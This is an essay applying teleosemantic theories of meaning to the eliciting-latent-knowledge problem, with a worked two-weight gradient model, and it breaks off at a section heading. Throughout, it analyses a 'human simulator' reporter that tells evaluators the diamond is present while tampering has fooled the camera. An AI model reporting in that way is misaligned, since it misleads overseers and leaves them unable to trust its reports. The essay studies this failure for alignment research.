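# What a trained eliciting-latent-knowledge reporter means, according to theories that ground meaning in selection history

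## A reporter trained on human answers, and the idea that history fixes meaning

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that predicts events accurately has presumably learned a good deal about them, including things its trainers cannot see. The trainers would like a second component to report what the model has learned. But they can supply only their own answers as training examples, and those answers stop being reliable where the model has information the trainers lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example, a vault with a diamond in it.

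Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and language which hold that what a state means depends on its function. That function usually depends on the state's history, meaning what natural selection, learning or a similar process favoured it, or the mechanism that produces it, for doing. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Nicholas Shea have each worked out a detailed version, mostly with animals and people in mind. A component trained on human answers also has a history, which may be of a comparable kind, so one can ask whether its output "the diamond is in the room" is about the diamond or about what a human would judge. No published work appears to apply the three theories to this question, so any answer here is an application of them, not a claim that Millikan, Papineau or Shea has made.

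### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system does it instead. The system's core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the system carries out those actions. Humans rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose predicted video rates well.

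The design is attractive because the humans only have to look at the results and never have to follow the actions, but this is also its flaw. A plan too complicated for anyone to follow might keep a thief out, or it might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video would look just as good in each case. Christiano and colleagues grant that extra cameras are worth having, but they do not want to depend on them. They think it is dangerous and unstable if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

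Their alternative is to ask the network about the situation. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera. It could hardly have predicted the video correctly without taking the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. The reporter is a second output on the same network that answers questions about the situation from the predictor's internal states. It shares all the computation used to work out what is happening. Before accepting a plan, the evaluators ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, or whether the video shows what is really happening. If the reporter answers "no", they can reject the plan, even if nobody understands how the tampering would have worked.

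The reporter is difficult to train because human evaluators would often get the hard cases wrong, which leaves no reliable answers to train on. Trainers can get reliable answers for easy cases by letting a weak AI run the actuators, so that any tampering it attempts is obvious to a person watching. That person looks at the video and the actions and supplies the label, the answer against which the training procedure scores the reporter. The trainers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will keep answering honestly when the questions get hard. This hope has some basis, because the predictor already understands the situation, and the most natural way to answer questions might be to put that understanding into words.

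### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Given the values of some nodes, one can compute the probabilities of the other nodes' values. In the predictor's net, the action sequence is at the top, the two parts of the video, before and after, are at the bottom, and the variables the predictor has found useful are in between. These might range from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, infers a joint probability distribution over everything else, and uses it to predict the second part. The human's net has its own variables. A human labeller sees the actions and both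 parts of the video, infers values for the rest, and answers from the nodes relevant to the question.

Christiano and colleagues admit that real networks are messier than this. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, so one coherent case in which a method fails is enough to rule it out.

A direct translator converts the predictor's finished picture of the situation into the human's terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human's variable to the value that covers those coordinates, and uses that value to answer.

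A human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It copies only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, which is all a human labeller would have had. It then runs the human's own inference on these and outputs the answer the human would have given. The simulator fills in the human's net with what the human would believe after watching, rather than with what the human ought to believe, as the translator does.

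A little notation shows why training cannot tell them apart. Write *b* for the first part of the video, *a* for the actions, *v* for the second part, *q* for a question and *z* for the predictor's internal state. A reporter *r* gives the answer *r*(*q*, *z*), and its training loss is

*L*(*r*) = the average, over training cases, of *ℓ*(*b*, *a*, *v*, *q*, *r*(*q*, *z*)),

where *ℓ* is the penalty that a human gives an answer, zero for a good one. This compresses the code that Christiano and colleagues give in an appendix. Now let *J* be the answer a human would give after watching the video. The simulator outputs *J* in every case, because that is how it works. The translator outputs whatever the predictor's picture implies about the room. If the training set contains only cases in which the human judges correctly and the predictor also has the room right, then the translator's answer equals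 *J* in every one of them. The two reporters incur the same penalty case by case, and so *L*(translator) = *L*(simulator).

The data therefore give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, no basis for selecting one over the other. If the humans mislabel some cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. With perfect labels, something other than the score on the data must decide between the two, such as a bias of the learning procedure towards one sort of computation. The inputs to *ℓ* are the video, the actions, the question and the answer, and do not include the state of the room.

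The reporters give different answers in the fooled-camera case, in which the diamond is gone but the video would convince a human that it is there. The translator answers "no" because the predictor represents the diamond as gone. The simulator answers "yes" because it reproduces the inference a human would make from the video. If evaluators rely on a simulator, the search procedure again favours plans that fool the camera, and the reporter now also says that the diamond is there.

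Christiano and colleagues keep to cases as plain as this one. A thief who leaves a fake and runs off with the real diamond has clearly removed it. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is harder to classify, and they set such cases aside. Even for the plain cases, they don't explain what makes a translation correct. They concede in a footnote that they have no precise way to specify what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect such functions to exist. Their intuitive picture is that each net predicts well because it really corresponds to the world in some way, and that a translation should go from the predictor's net to the world and from there to the human's net. They suggest that a better philosophical understanding of that correspondence is one possible approach to ELK, though they are not sure that anyone needs it. Philosophers have debated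 the correspondence for decades under the name "content".

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

According to Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, all representations have truth conditions. A sentence, a belief or a map divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not. It is harder to explain how ink, sound waves or an arrangement of neurons could come to have such conditions. If interpreting a sentence means having a thought with the same truth condition, then people's interpretations can't be the full explanation, because the thought's truth condition needs explaining too, and appealing to more thoughts starts a regress. Some states must therefore have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

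The obvious candidate for how this could happen is correlation, or regular causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the simplest version the crude causal theory. On this theory, a state R means that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is what always causes R. Suppose Joan normally comes to believe that there is a cat when there is one, but one day a small fox causes the same belief. Joan has made a mistake. On the crude causal theory, however, the fox is now among the causes of beliefs of that type, so the belief must mean something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The same reasoning turns every would-be error into a true belief with a broader meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or".

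Demanding a stricter correlation does not help. As the philosopher Fred Dretske defined indication, an event indicates a state of affairs only if, under the local conditions, the state of affairs is certain given the event. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* includes his example of a doorbell. As long as only people ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates this. A ring can never indicate a visitor who is not there, because it indicates a visitor only if one is certain to be there. Dretske concluded that representing cannot simply be indicating, since misrepresentation is possible and misindication is not.

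Correlation also fails to explain why a map is about a territory but the territory is not about the map. Abram Demski makes this point in *Teleosemantics!*, an informal essay that touches on ELK. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, is symmetrical, so the map carries exactly as much information about the territory as the territory carries about the map.

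A reporter shows the problem of error especially clearly. Throughout training, it outputs "yes" when there is a diamond in the room, which is also when a human would judge that there is one. Suppose the reporter has become a human simulator and later outputs "yes" when the pedestal is empty. On a crude causal theory, whatever caused this output is part of what "yes" means, so the report meant "a diamond or a good enough fake" all along. Calling the report false requires a standard of correctness that the reporter's own behaviour does not set.

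### Function as the standard

Biology has a roughly suitable notion of function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On the etiological theory of functions, which most teleosemanticists adopt, an item's function is the effect that led selection to favour items of its type. This effect is called a selected-effect function, and it explains why the trait or mechanism persisted or spread.

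Larry Wright proposed an early version in the 1970s, in which Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it results in Z. The earlier text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that requiring Z to actually result makes it hard to see how anything could malfunction, and later theorists drop this requirement. Karen Neander's definition for physiology refers only to the past. An item's proper function is to do what items of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind them. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has secreting melatonin as its function, which is why it counts as damaged. This standard is still descriptive, because it is based on which past effects kept a type going, and no conclusion follows about what anyone ought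 to do.

Teleosemantics applies this standard to meaning. Papineau introduces the idea with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. Suppose, though Papineau does not claim this, that clouds and aeroplanes set off the vast majority of eagle calls. A theory based on correlation would have trouble excluding clouds from the call's meaning. But the call benefited the monkeys only when there was an eagle, and that benefit explains why calling and looking up persisted. So the call means that an eagle is near, and it is false when only a cloud is there, however often that happens. Papineau compares this to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

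Papineau and others allow that learning, not only evolution, can give a state its function. A brand-new item can also get a function from the functions of the device that produced it. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls this a "derived proper function". A reporter's answer about a plan that nobody has tried would have to get its function in some such way. All of this assumes that training by gradient descent can confer functions. It also has the awkward consequence that a perfect copy of a trained reporter that arose by pure chance would have no functions.

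### The frog

The stock example in this literature is the frog, which Colin Allen, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, describes as the fairy-tale animal of philosophers interested in misrepresentation. The example is based on real experiments. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of the eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects but not to changes in the general lighting. Such a fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. The experimenters were tempted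 to call these fibres "bug perceivers". A frog will leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat, but it will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

A frog will sometimes snap at a small moving object that is not food. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the signal from its eye means. If the signal means that there is a fly, or that there is frog food, then it is false. If it means that there is something small, dark and moving, then it is true, and the frog saw correctly even though the object was not food.

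History alone does not settle this. Jerry Fodor imagined a frog's habitat in which the flies and the small, dark, moving things are exactly the same objects. He argued that if it was adaptive for frogs to snap at flies, it was equally adaptive for them to snap at small, dark, moving things, so nothing in the history favours one description over the other. Teleosemanticists have answered him, but they disagree about which part of the evolutionary past fixes the signal's content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute, Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the signal and asks what had to be present for snapping to benefit past frogs. Her answer is frog food. Neander looks at the visual system and asks what it could have evolved to respond to. No frog's eye is sensitive to nutritional value, so on her theory the signal means that something small, dark and moving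 is there.

The reporter's position is similar. In its training set, the diamond is present exactly when the video would convince a human, just as food is present in Fodor's imaginary pond exactly when there is a small dark shape. The frog is the easier case in one respect, because the fly it catches is itself the meal. A reporter that answers "yes" gets low loss by matching a human's label, and the diamond affects that label only through someone looking at a video.

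### World content and judgement content

A reporter's statement "the diamond is in the room" has two main candidate meanings. If it has *world content*, it is true if and only if the diamond is in the room. If it has *judgement content*, it is true if and only if a human shown the video would judge that the diamond is in the room, even if no human ever watches it.

| Case | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer | "The diamond is in the room", given world content | The same report, given judgement content |
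|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, and the video shows it | yes | yes | true | true |
| Diamond gone, and the video shows that | no | no | false | false |
| Diamond gone, but the video is convincing (the fooled-camera case) | no | yes | false | true |
| Diamond present, but the video suggests it has gone | yes | no | true | false |

The table is for a predictor that has the facts right. Error-free training uses only cases where the human's verdict on the video matches what is in the room, and in those cases an answer has the same truth value whether it has world content or judgement content. In the fooled-camera case, a simulator's "yes" is false if it has world content and true if it has judgement content.

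Other contents would also fit the training data, such as "the camera shows a diamond" or "there is either a diamond or a convincing fake". World content and judgement content deserve the attention because evaluators want to hear about the first and have reason to fear they are getting the second. A theory may also leave the reporter's content indeterminate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau once thought content was indeterminate in creatures without beliefs and desires, but he has since given up that position.

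### Computation, meaning and evidence

What a reporter computes, what its reports mean and what a listener may infer from them are separate questions. The labels "direct translator" and "human simulator" describe what a reporter computes, so they don't establish that the first reports on the diamond and the second on the human judgement.

A reporter's computation is a fact about its mechanism, namely which of the predictor's states it reads and what it does with them. An engineer with good enough tools could establish this without deciding what the reporter's answers mean, much as Lettvin and colleagues could find out what a nerve fibre responds to without deciding whether the fibre stands for flies or for food.

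A report's meaning lies in its truth conditions, and on a historical theory the reporter's present mechanism does not fix those on its own. The frog's eye picks out small dark shapes, but Millikan takes its signal to mean food. By the same reasoning, a reporter that works by simulating a human might still be making false reports about a diamond. Whether it is depends on its history and how one interprets that history.

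The inferences a listener may draw depend on how the reports vary with the state of the room, and on how much the listener knows about this. Someone who knows that a reporter is a simulator learns little from its "yes" except that the video is convincing, whatever the word means. Someone who has established that a reporter is a translator, and that the predictor is reliable, can safely act on its "yes", even if some theory were to assign that "yes" judgement content. Demski's *Teleosemantics!* has an everyday parallel. A person remarks that someone's hair is a mess, for no reason except that it is noticeable. The remark means that the hair is a mess. The hearer may suspect that the speaker dislikes them, or is a close enough friend to tease them, and may well be right, but the speaker did not choose the words to convey either.

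Demski also thinks it plausible that in ELK people care about the raw informational content. This seems correct for guarding a diamond, since deciding what a simulator's answers mean won't make them any safer to act on. But people also want to say that a reporter is honest or deceptive, or that it has made an error or told the truth, and these descriptions make sense only if its reports have truth conditions. Demski similarly argues that people need to understand what honesty would be in an AI system before they can police it. If a simulator's reports had judgement content, its "yes" in the fooled-camera case would be true, and whoever took it as a statement about a diamond would be the one making the mistake.

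ELK is hard partly because the trainers of a reporter have no access to the physical truth in the hard cases and so cannot train on it. This restriction does not apply to the question of what the reporter's outputs mean. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* borrows from philosophy the radical interpreter, a hypothetical being who knows everything relevant to what a language means but does not yet understand the language. A radical interpreter would have access to the physical truth if interpretation required it. So the outputs of the reporters that people do train may have a definite meaning, even if nobody ever finds a training method that reliably yields a direct translator.

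### The printed answer and the states behind it

Several things in a reporter might have a meaning. A content's vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries it. The word that the reporter prints is one vehicle. Others are the activation patterns from which it computes the word and the predictor states behind those patterns. These vehicles need not all have the same content. Papineau illustrates the general point with vision. An edge detector produces signals that a further mechanism uses to build representations of whole objects. The signals represent edges because that mechanism treats them in ways that suit edges, and the mechanism's outputs represent objects because of how other mechanisms use them.

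In a human simulator, one activation pattern might represent the predicted video and another what a human would believe on seeing it, but the output is still an English word answering an English question about a diamond. Similarly, a clerk who fills in a form by guessing what his manager would write is thinking about the manager, although the form is about the invoices. One could consistently hold that the simulator's inner states concern human judgements while its printed "yes" concerns the diamond. A direct translator could conceivably have the opposite split, with an inner state that tracks the diamond and an output that concerns human judgements because training shaped it to agree with people's answers.

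The words "diamond" and "room" also had meanings before anyone trained a reporter to use them. In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski describes a linguistic community as a group making a shared map of reality, which has to enforce the intended meanings of its words. A machine's printed answers might take on those public meanings even if its activation patterns don't, since nobody outside the machine reads or corrects those patterns. The predictor's states have a different history from the reporter that reads them, because the predictor was trained on what the camera showed and the reporter on what people said.

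## Whether gradient descent gives a reporter functions

On a historical theory, the predictor's and the reporter's training can help determine what their states mean only if training confers functions. Everyone in this literature accepts that natural selection confers functions, but gradient descent does not look much like natural selection. How much that difference matters depends on why natural selection confers functions. The reason could be that organisms copy themselves, or only that a trait's past effects explain why the trait is still there.

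### One network and no rivals

Natural selection works on many organisms that differ from one another, some of which leave more offspring than others. Neander's definition of a proper function therefore mentions a genotype that selection favoured. A reporter in training is a single network with one set of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. At each step, gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing reproduces, and no competing network dies out. A strict selected-effect theorist could say that a trained reporter has no functions, just as a pebble worn smooth by the sea has none.

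Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, disagree. They describe the training of large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict the next word or word-part of a text, as artificial selection. They argue that configurations of weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive training, much as traits that raise fitness are more likely to persist. A configuration's function therefore depends on its role in reducing prediction error. They see one crucial difference, which is that mutation is random while gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the error. They think this is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes supply a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

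They are probably right about randomness, since a breeder who could order a mutation instead of waiting for one would still keep it for its effects. But the lack of rivals is a more serious disanalogy, and their reply doesn't address it. Describing configurations as "more likely" to survive suits a procedure that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Gradient descent calculates which small change would help most and overwrites the old configuration with the result, so the alternatives never exist.

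A smaller difficulty is that a gradient measures what a slightly larger weight *would* do, whereas a selected effect is something that earlier items of the type *did*. The first training step can change a weight that starts at zero, even though that weight has not yet contributed to any answer. After that, the weight does contribute, and later steps strengthen or weaken it depending on how the resulting answers compare with the labels. So, apart from the first step, a trained weight has roughly the kind of history that a selected effect requires.

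Some philosophers had already dropped the requirement of copying, for reasons unconnected with AI. Justin Garson did so to account for the brain, where some synapses survive and others disappear, but none has offspring. On his generalised selected-effects theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction, or merely its differential retention, within a population. The population condition prevents the theory from counting hardness as a pebble's function. A hard pebble outlasts the soft ones on a beach, but it doesn't affect the soft ones' chances of lasting, so the pebbles do not form a population in Garson's sense.

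Shea's theory requires even less. As Landau and Keren (2026) summarise it in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, functions can come from learning, design and stabilisation as well as from evolution, provided that internal states reliably guide successful behaviour. Learning from feedback can stabilise a behaviour in one individual, without a population. A reporter that changes in response to penalties on its answers seems to be a clear case of this. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find it less clear that LLMs undergo the relevant kind of selection. One can argue that they do, at least as much as other artefacts, because developers make so many choices in building them. But their paper also cites Shea for the view that learning may be enough without selection.

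The objection therefore works only for someone who holds that functions require reproduction. People's learned habits don't reproduce either, so that person must trace any functions those habits have to the evolution of the capacity to learn. A reporter has no such evolved capacity behind it, though it does have designers.

### What training keeps

If training retains anything, the value of an individual weight is a poor candidate for what it retains. Almost every training step changes that value, and in a large network a single weight takes part in many unrelated computations.

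A circuit, meaning a group of weights that together carry out some computation, is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method equivalent to placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there. It then lost the components that had stored the memorised answers. One mechanism had replaced another inside a single network, even though the first had given the right answer to every training example. This replacement is close to what Garson's theory requires.

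One could also say that training keeps a disposition to answer in certain ways, since the loss depends on the answers and not on how the network reached them. On error-free data, a direct translator and a human simulator have the same history as dispositions but different histories as circuits. The translator's circuit achieved low loss by reading the predictor's variable for the diamond, and the simulator's by working out what a person would say. So a theorist who assigns functions to dispositions has less history to work with than one who assigns them to circuits.

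Goldstein and Levinstein think the states that represent the world are activations, not weights or dispositions. Activations last only while the network is processing an input, so training cannot retain them. Presumably they get derived proper functions, in Millikan's sense, from the weights that produce them. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and allow functions that last no longer than the activations do. An LLM can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning, partly because other researchers have found that it behaves like a virtual form of gradient descent, and they think it can set a standard of correctness for the outputs. By that reasoning, a reporter that had only seen twenty labelled videos in its prompt could have functions too, but it is hard to see how a theory of retention would apply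 to it.

### Prediction first, answers later

A reporter reads a predictor that has already had its own long training. LLMs have a similar two-stage history. They learn to predict text in pre-training, and in fine-tuning they learn, for example, to produce outputs that human raters prefer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish an LLM's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. Predictions are judged against text, so the proximate function cannot make the model's states correct or incorrect about the world. An ultimate function might, if it were something like describing the world correctly. They think fine-tuning on human feedback is a promising source of such functions, because developers usually ask raters to favour truthful answers. If a model trained this way produces a falsehood, it has failed to perform one of its functions,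 and so it has misrepresented the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think, more tentatively, that pre-training might be enough in narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that a second network could predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When the experimenters edited those activations, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed accordingly. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, learning the rules of the game is plausibly the most efficient way to reduce prediction error, so the network acquires the further function of predicting legal moves.

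The same reasoning might give a function to the SmartVault predictor's variable for the diamond. If tracking the diamond made the footage predictable, then training kept the variable because it tracked the diamond. Learning from video instead of text would not be enough to give the variable this function. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, gets any world-involving function from that training.

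Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pretraining or fine-tuning gives an LLM's internal states the kind of content that thoughts have. An LLM trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression referred to anything would plausibly still become good at predicting the next token, so success at that task does not seem to involve the world. Patrick Butlin reached the same conclusion in 2021, though Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his position. Grindrod also finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Before it had any fine-tuning of its own, GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models at a range of language tasks. Grindrod leaves open whether LLM outputs are meaningful, but concludes that a theory of public language is the better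 place to look for their meaning.

Grindrod's complaint that fine-tuning is a marginal addition has little force against a reporter, because training on human answers is the reason a reporter answers questions. Also, under a theory of functions, a mechanism's function depends on why it is present, which has no obvious connection to its share of the total training. His argument about pre-training is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the predictor, and a predictor of real footage has learned from images that a real room produced.

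Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of fine-tuning has a different weakness. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and they are sometimes wrong. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, takes nearly the opposite view of fine-tuning. It argues that the internal features of pre-trained LLMs represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and annotations. To choose between these views, it helps to know what gradient descent does when the labels are wrong.

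### A reporter with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows some of this. Suppose the predictor has already computed two quantities. One, *d*, is +1 if the diamond is present and −1 if it is not. The other, *h*, is +1 if a human who saw the video would say that the diamond is there and −1 otherwise. The label *y* is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The reporter consists of two weights, *a* and *b* (the letters no longer stand for actions and footage). It forms a sum, the logit,

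*z* = *a*·*d* + *b*·*h*,

and answers "yes" with probability σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If *b* were zero and *a* positive, this would be a tiny direct translator. With the roles reversed it would be a tiny human simulator. The penalty is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−*y*·*z*)), which is small when the reporter is confident and agrees with the label. Both weights start at zero. The steps are so small that training becomes a continuous process, called gradient flow, in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the average loss.

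With perfect labels and no misleading videos, *d* = *h* = *y* in every case. Then *y*·*z* is always *a* + *b*, and if a prime marks a rate of change over training time *t*,

*a*′ = *b*′ = σ(−(*a* + *b*)).

The weights start equal and grow at the same rate, so they stay equal however long training lasts. In the fooled-camera case, where *d* = −1 and *h* = +1, the logit is *b* − *a* = 0 and the reporter answers "yes" with probability 0.5. Christiano and colleagues left open which of the two reporters gradient descent would find on such data. Here it produces an even blend of the two instead. With more training, the blend becomes more confident when *d* and *h* agree, but its probability of answering "yes" stays at 0.5 whenever they differ.

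Each weight also limits the other's growth. If *b* were fixed at zero, *a* would reach 4.57 by *t* = 100. When both can change, *a* reaches only 2.64, because *b* has already removed some of the error that would have made *a* grow. So the weights, unlike pebbles on a beach, affect each other's prospects, and perhaps they count as a very small population in Garson's sense. But neither does better than the other, so there is no differential retention between them.

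The tie depends on the scale at which the predictor happens to encode *d* and *h*. If it stores *d* at twice the size and the labels stay the same, the logit becomes 2*a*·*d* + *b*·*h*. Then *a* grows twice as fast as *b*, so the logit in the fooled-camera case is *b* − 2*a* = −3*b*, an increasingly confident "no" as *b* grows.

Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved a general theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) about linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs as this reporter does. When some choice of weights gets every training example right, many other choices may do so too. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the one that separates the examples by the widest margin for a given overall size of the weights. If *d* and *h* are on the same scale, those weights are equal. A learning procedure can therefore lead to a particular solution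 even when many others fit the data. The theorem does not establish which reporter would come out of a deep network, where the predictor's states may not contain anything as tidy as *d* and *h*.

### One mistaken label in a hundred

Now let a fraction ε of the training cases be ones in which the camera fools the labeller, so that *d* = −*h* and *y* = *h*. The weights change at the rates

*a*′ = (1 − ε)·σ(−(*a* + *b*)) − ε·σ(−(*b* − *a*)),

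*b*′ = (1 − ε)·σ(−(*a* + *b*)) + ε·σ(−(*b* − *a*)).

The correct labels push both weights up, while the mistaken ones push *b* up and *a* down. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

(*b* − *a*)′ = 2ε·σ(−(*b* − *a*)).

The right-hand side is always positive, so the reporter leans towards the human's error from the first step. If 1 per cent of the labels are mistaken, *a* sets off at a rate of 0.49 and *b* at 0.50, and the gap then widens:

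| Training time *t* | *a* | *b* | Probability of "yes" in the fooled-camera case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 3.03 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 5.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 7.58 | 0.99 |

These values come from solving the equations exactly. If *u* = *b* − *a* and *s* = *a* + *b*, the solutions are *u* + e^*u* = 1 + 2ε*t* and *s* + e^*s* = 1 + 2(1 − ε)*t*. For large *t*, *u* is close to ln(2ε*t*) and *s* is close to ln(2(1 − ε)*t*). Since *a* is half of *s* − *u*, it settles near ½·ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.30 when ε is 1 per cent, while *b* grows without bound. Soudry's theorem gives the same result for the ratio of the weights, because the reporter with the widest margin reads only *h* once the data contain a mistaken label.

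Even so, the reporter never becomes a pure simulator of the human, because the diamond's state still affects its confidence, which is highest when that state matches the human's verdict. But whenever the two differ, the human's verdict has more weight, so the reporter always gives the human's answer the higher probability.

Christiano and colleagues treat data errors as a secondary problem, since training might produce a simulator even without them, but suggest several ways to handle them. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a human finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, or look for the few examples with an outsized influence on the reporter and then relabel or discard them. Most importantly, Christiano and colleagues expect that a procedure with an inductive bias towards the honest reporter,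 meaning a tendency to learn it when the data leave the choice open, would still learn it if few enough labels were wrong. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, they say, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable.

The two-weight reporter partly supports this. Its answer in the fooled-camera case depends on the error rate only through the product ε*t*, so rarer mistakes take proportionately longer to have the same effect. The probability of a wrong "yes" reaches 0.9 at about *t* = 510 if 1 in 100 labels are mistaken, and at about *t* = 51,000 if 1 in 10,000 are. If training stops long before then, the mistakes have little effect on the answer.

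An inductive bias also helps, but only for a time. Suppose again that the predictor stores *d* at twice the size, and that 1 per cent of the labels are still mistaken. The probability of "yes" in the fooled-camera case first falls to about 0.11, as the reporter learns to rely on the diamond, but then rises and passes one half at about *t* = 140. With perfect labels, the same reporter would have kept becoming more confident of the right answer. In this model, at least, the margin of error depends on when training stops as well as on how many mistakes there are.

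### Reinforced weights and the meaning of "yes"

Few theorists would accept that "yes" means whatever the larger weight reads, because a report's truth conditions would then change with the scale on which another component stores a number. On that view, with perfect labels and equal scales, the answer would be equally about the diamond and the human's judgement. If 1 per cent of the labels were mistaken, it would be mostly about the judgement. Storing *d* at twice the size would then make it mostly about the diamond for a while.

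The weights show how the reporter arrives at its answer, but teleosemanticists do not agree that this determines what the answer means. Millikan and Neander could agree about everything selection did to the frog's eye and still disagree about what its signal means. Similarly, two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the reporter's "yes" has world content or judgement content.

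The example also assumes that the predictor's states already have contents, with *d* representing the diamond and *h* the human's verdict, which a theory of content would have to explain. And it leaves open what the reporter was reinforced for. In the run with mistakes, every label agreed with *h*, and 99 in 100 agreed with *d*. The one label in 100 that disagreed with *d* could be evidence that the reporter's function is to match human judgement, or a case in which training rewarded a failure. With no mistakes in the data, the labels agree with both *d* and *h*, and the gradients would be the same on either description.

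## The argument that the reports are about human judgement

The diamond has no direct effect on a reporter's training loss, so one might conclude that the reporter's answers are about the labeller's verdict and not about the diamond. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. In training, the diamond affects the loss only through a chain. The diamond affects the video, the video affects the human's judgement, the judgement affects the label, and the training procedure computes the loss by comparing the label with the reporter's answer.
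2. Given the judgement, the diamond makes no further difference to the loss. In symbols, P(loss | judgement, diamond) = P(loss | judgement), where the bar means "given".
3. Training kept the reporter because its loss was low. What explains its retention is therefore its agreement with the judgement, not its agreement with the diamond.
4. A report is about whatever it had to agree with for training to keep the reporter.
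5. So "the diamond is in the room" has judgement content.

When knowing one variable makes another irrelevant in this way, the first *screens off* the second. Millikan, Papineau and Shea have not made this argument about a reporter, but alignment researchers have a similar worry. Christiano and colleagues trace it to "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone who points at a thing wants others to look at the thing, but the finger is closer. Similarly, trainers use labels to point at the diamond, but the reporter may end up modelling the labellers. Christiano and colleagues think this is essentially the same failure as the human simulator, which they regard as the central difficulty in ELK. Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with flawed data and with predictors that contain a model of their human overseer, while they are more concerned that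 a human's way of reasoning may be simple enough for training to favour copying it. They add that the simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since a human did produce them.

That worry is about which reporter training will find, while the five-step argument is about what the reports mean. None of the argument's premises is about how the reporter arrives at its answers, so if the argument is sound, even a direct translator trained on human labels makes reports about human judgement.

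### What the diamond adds to the judgement

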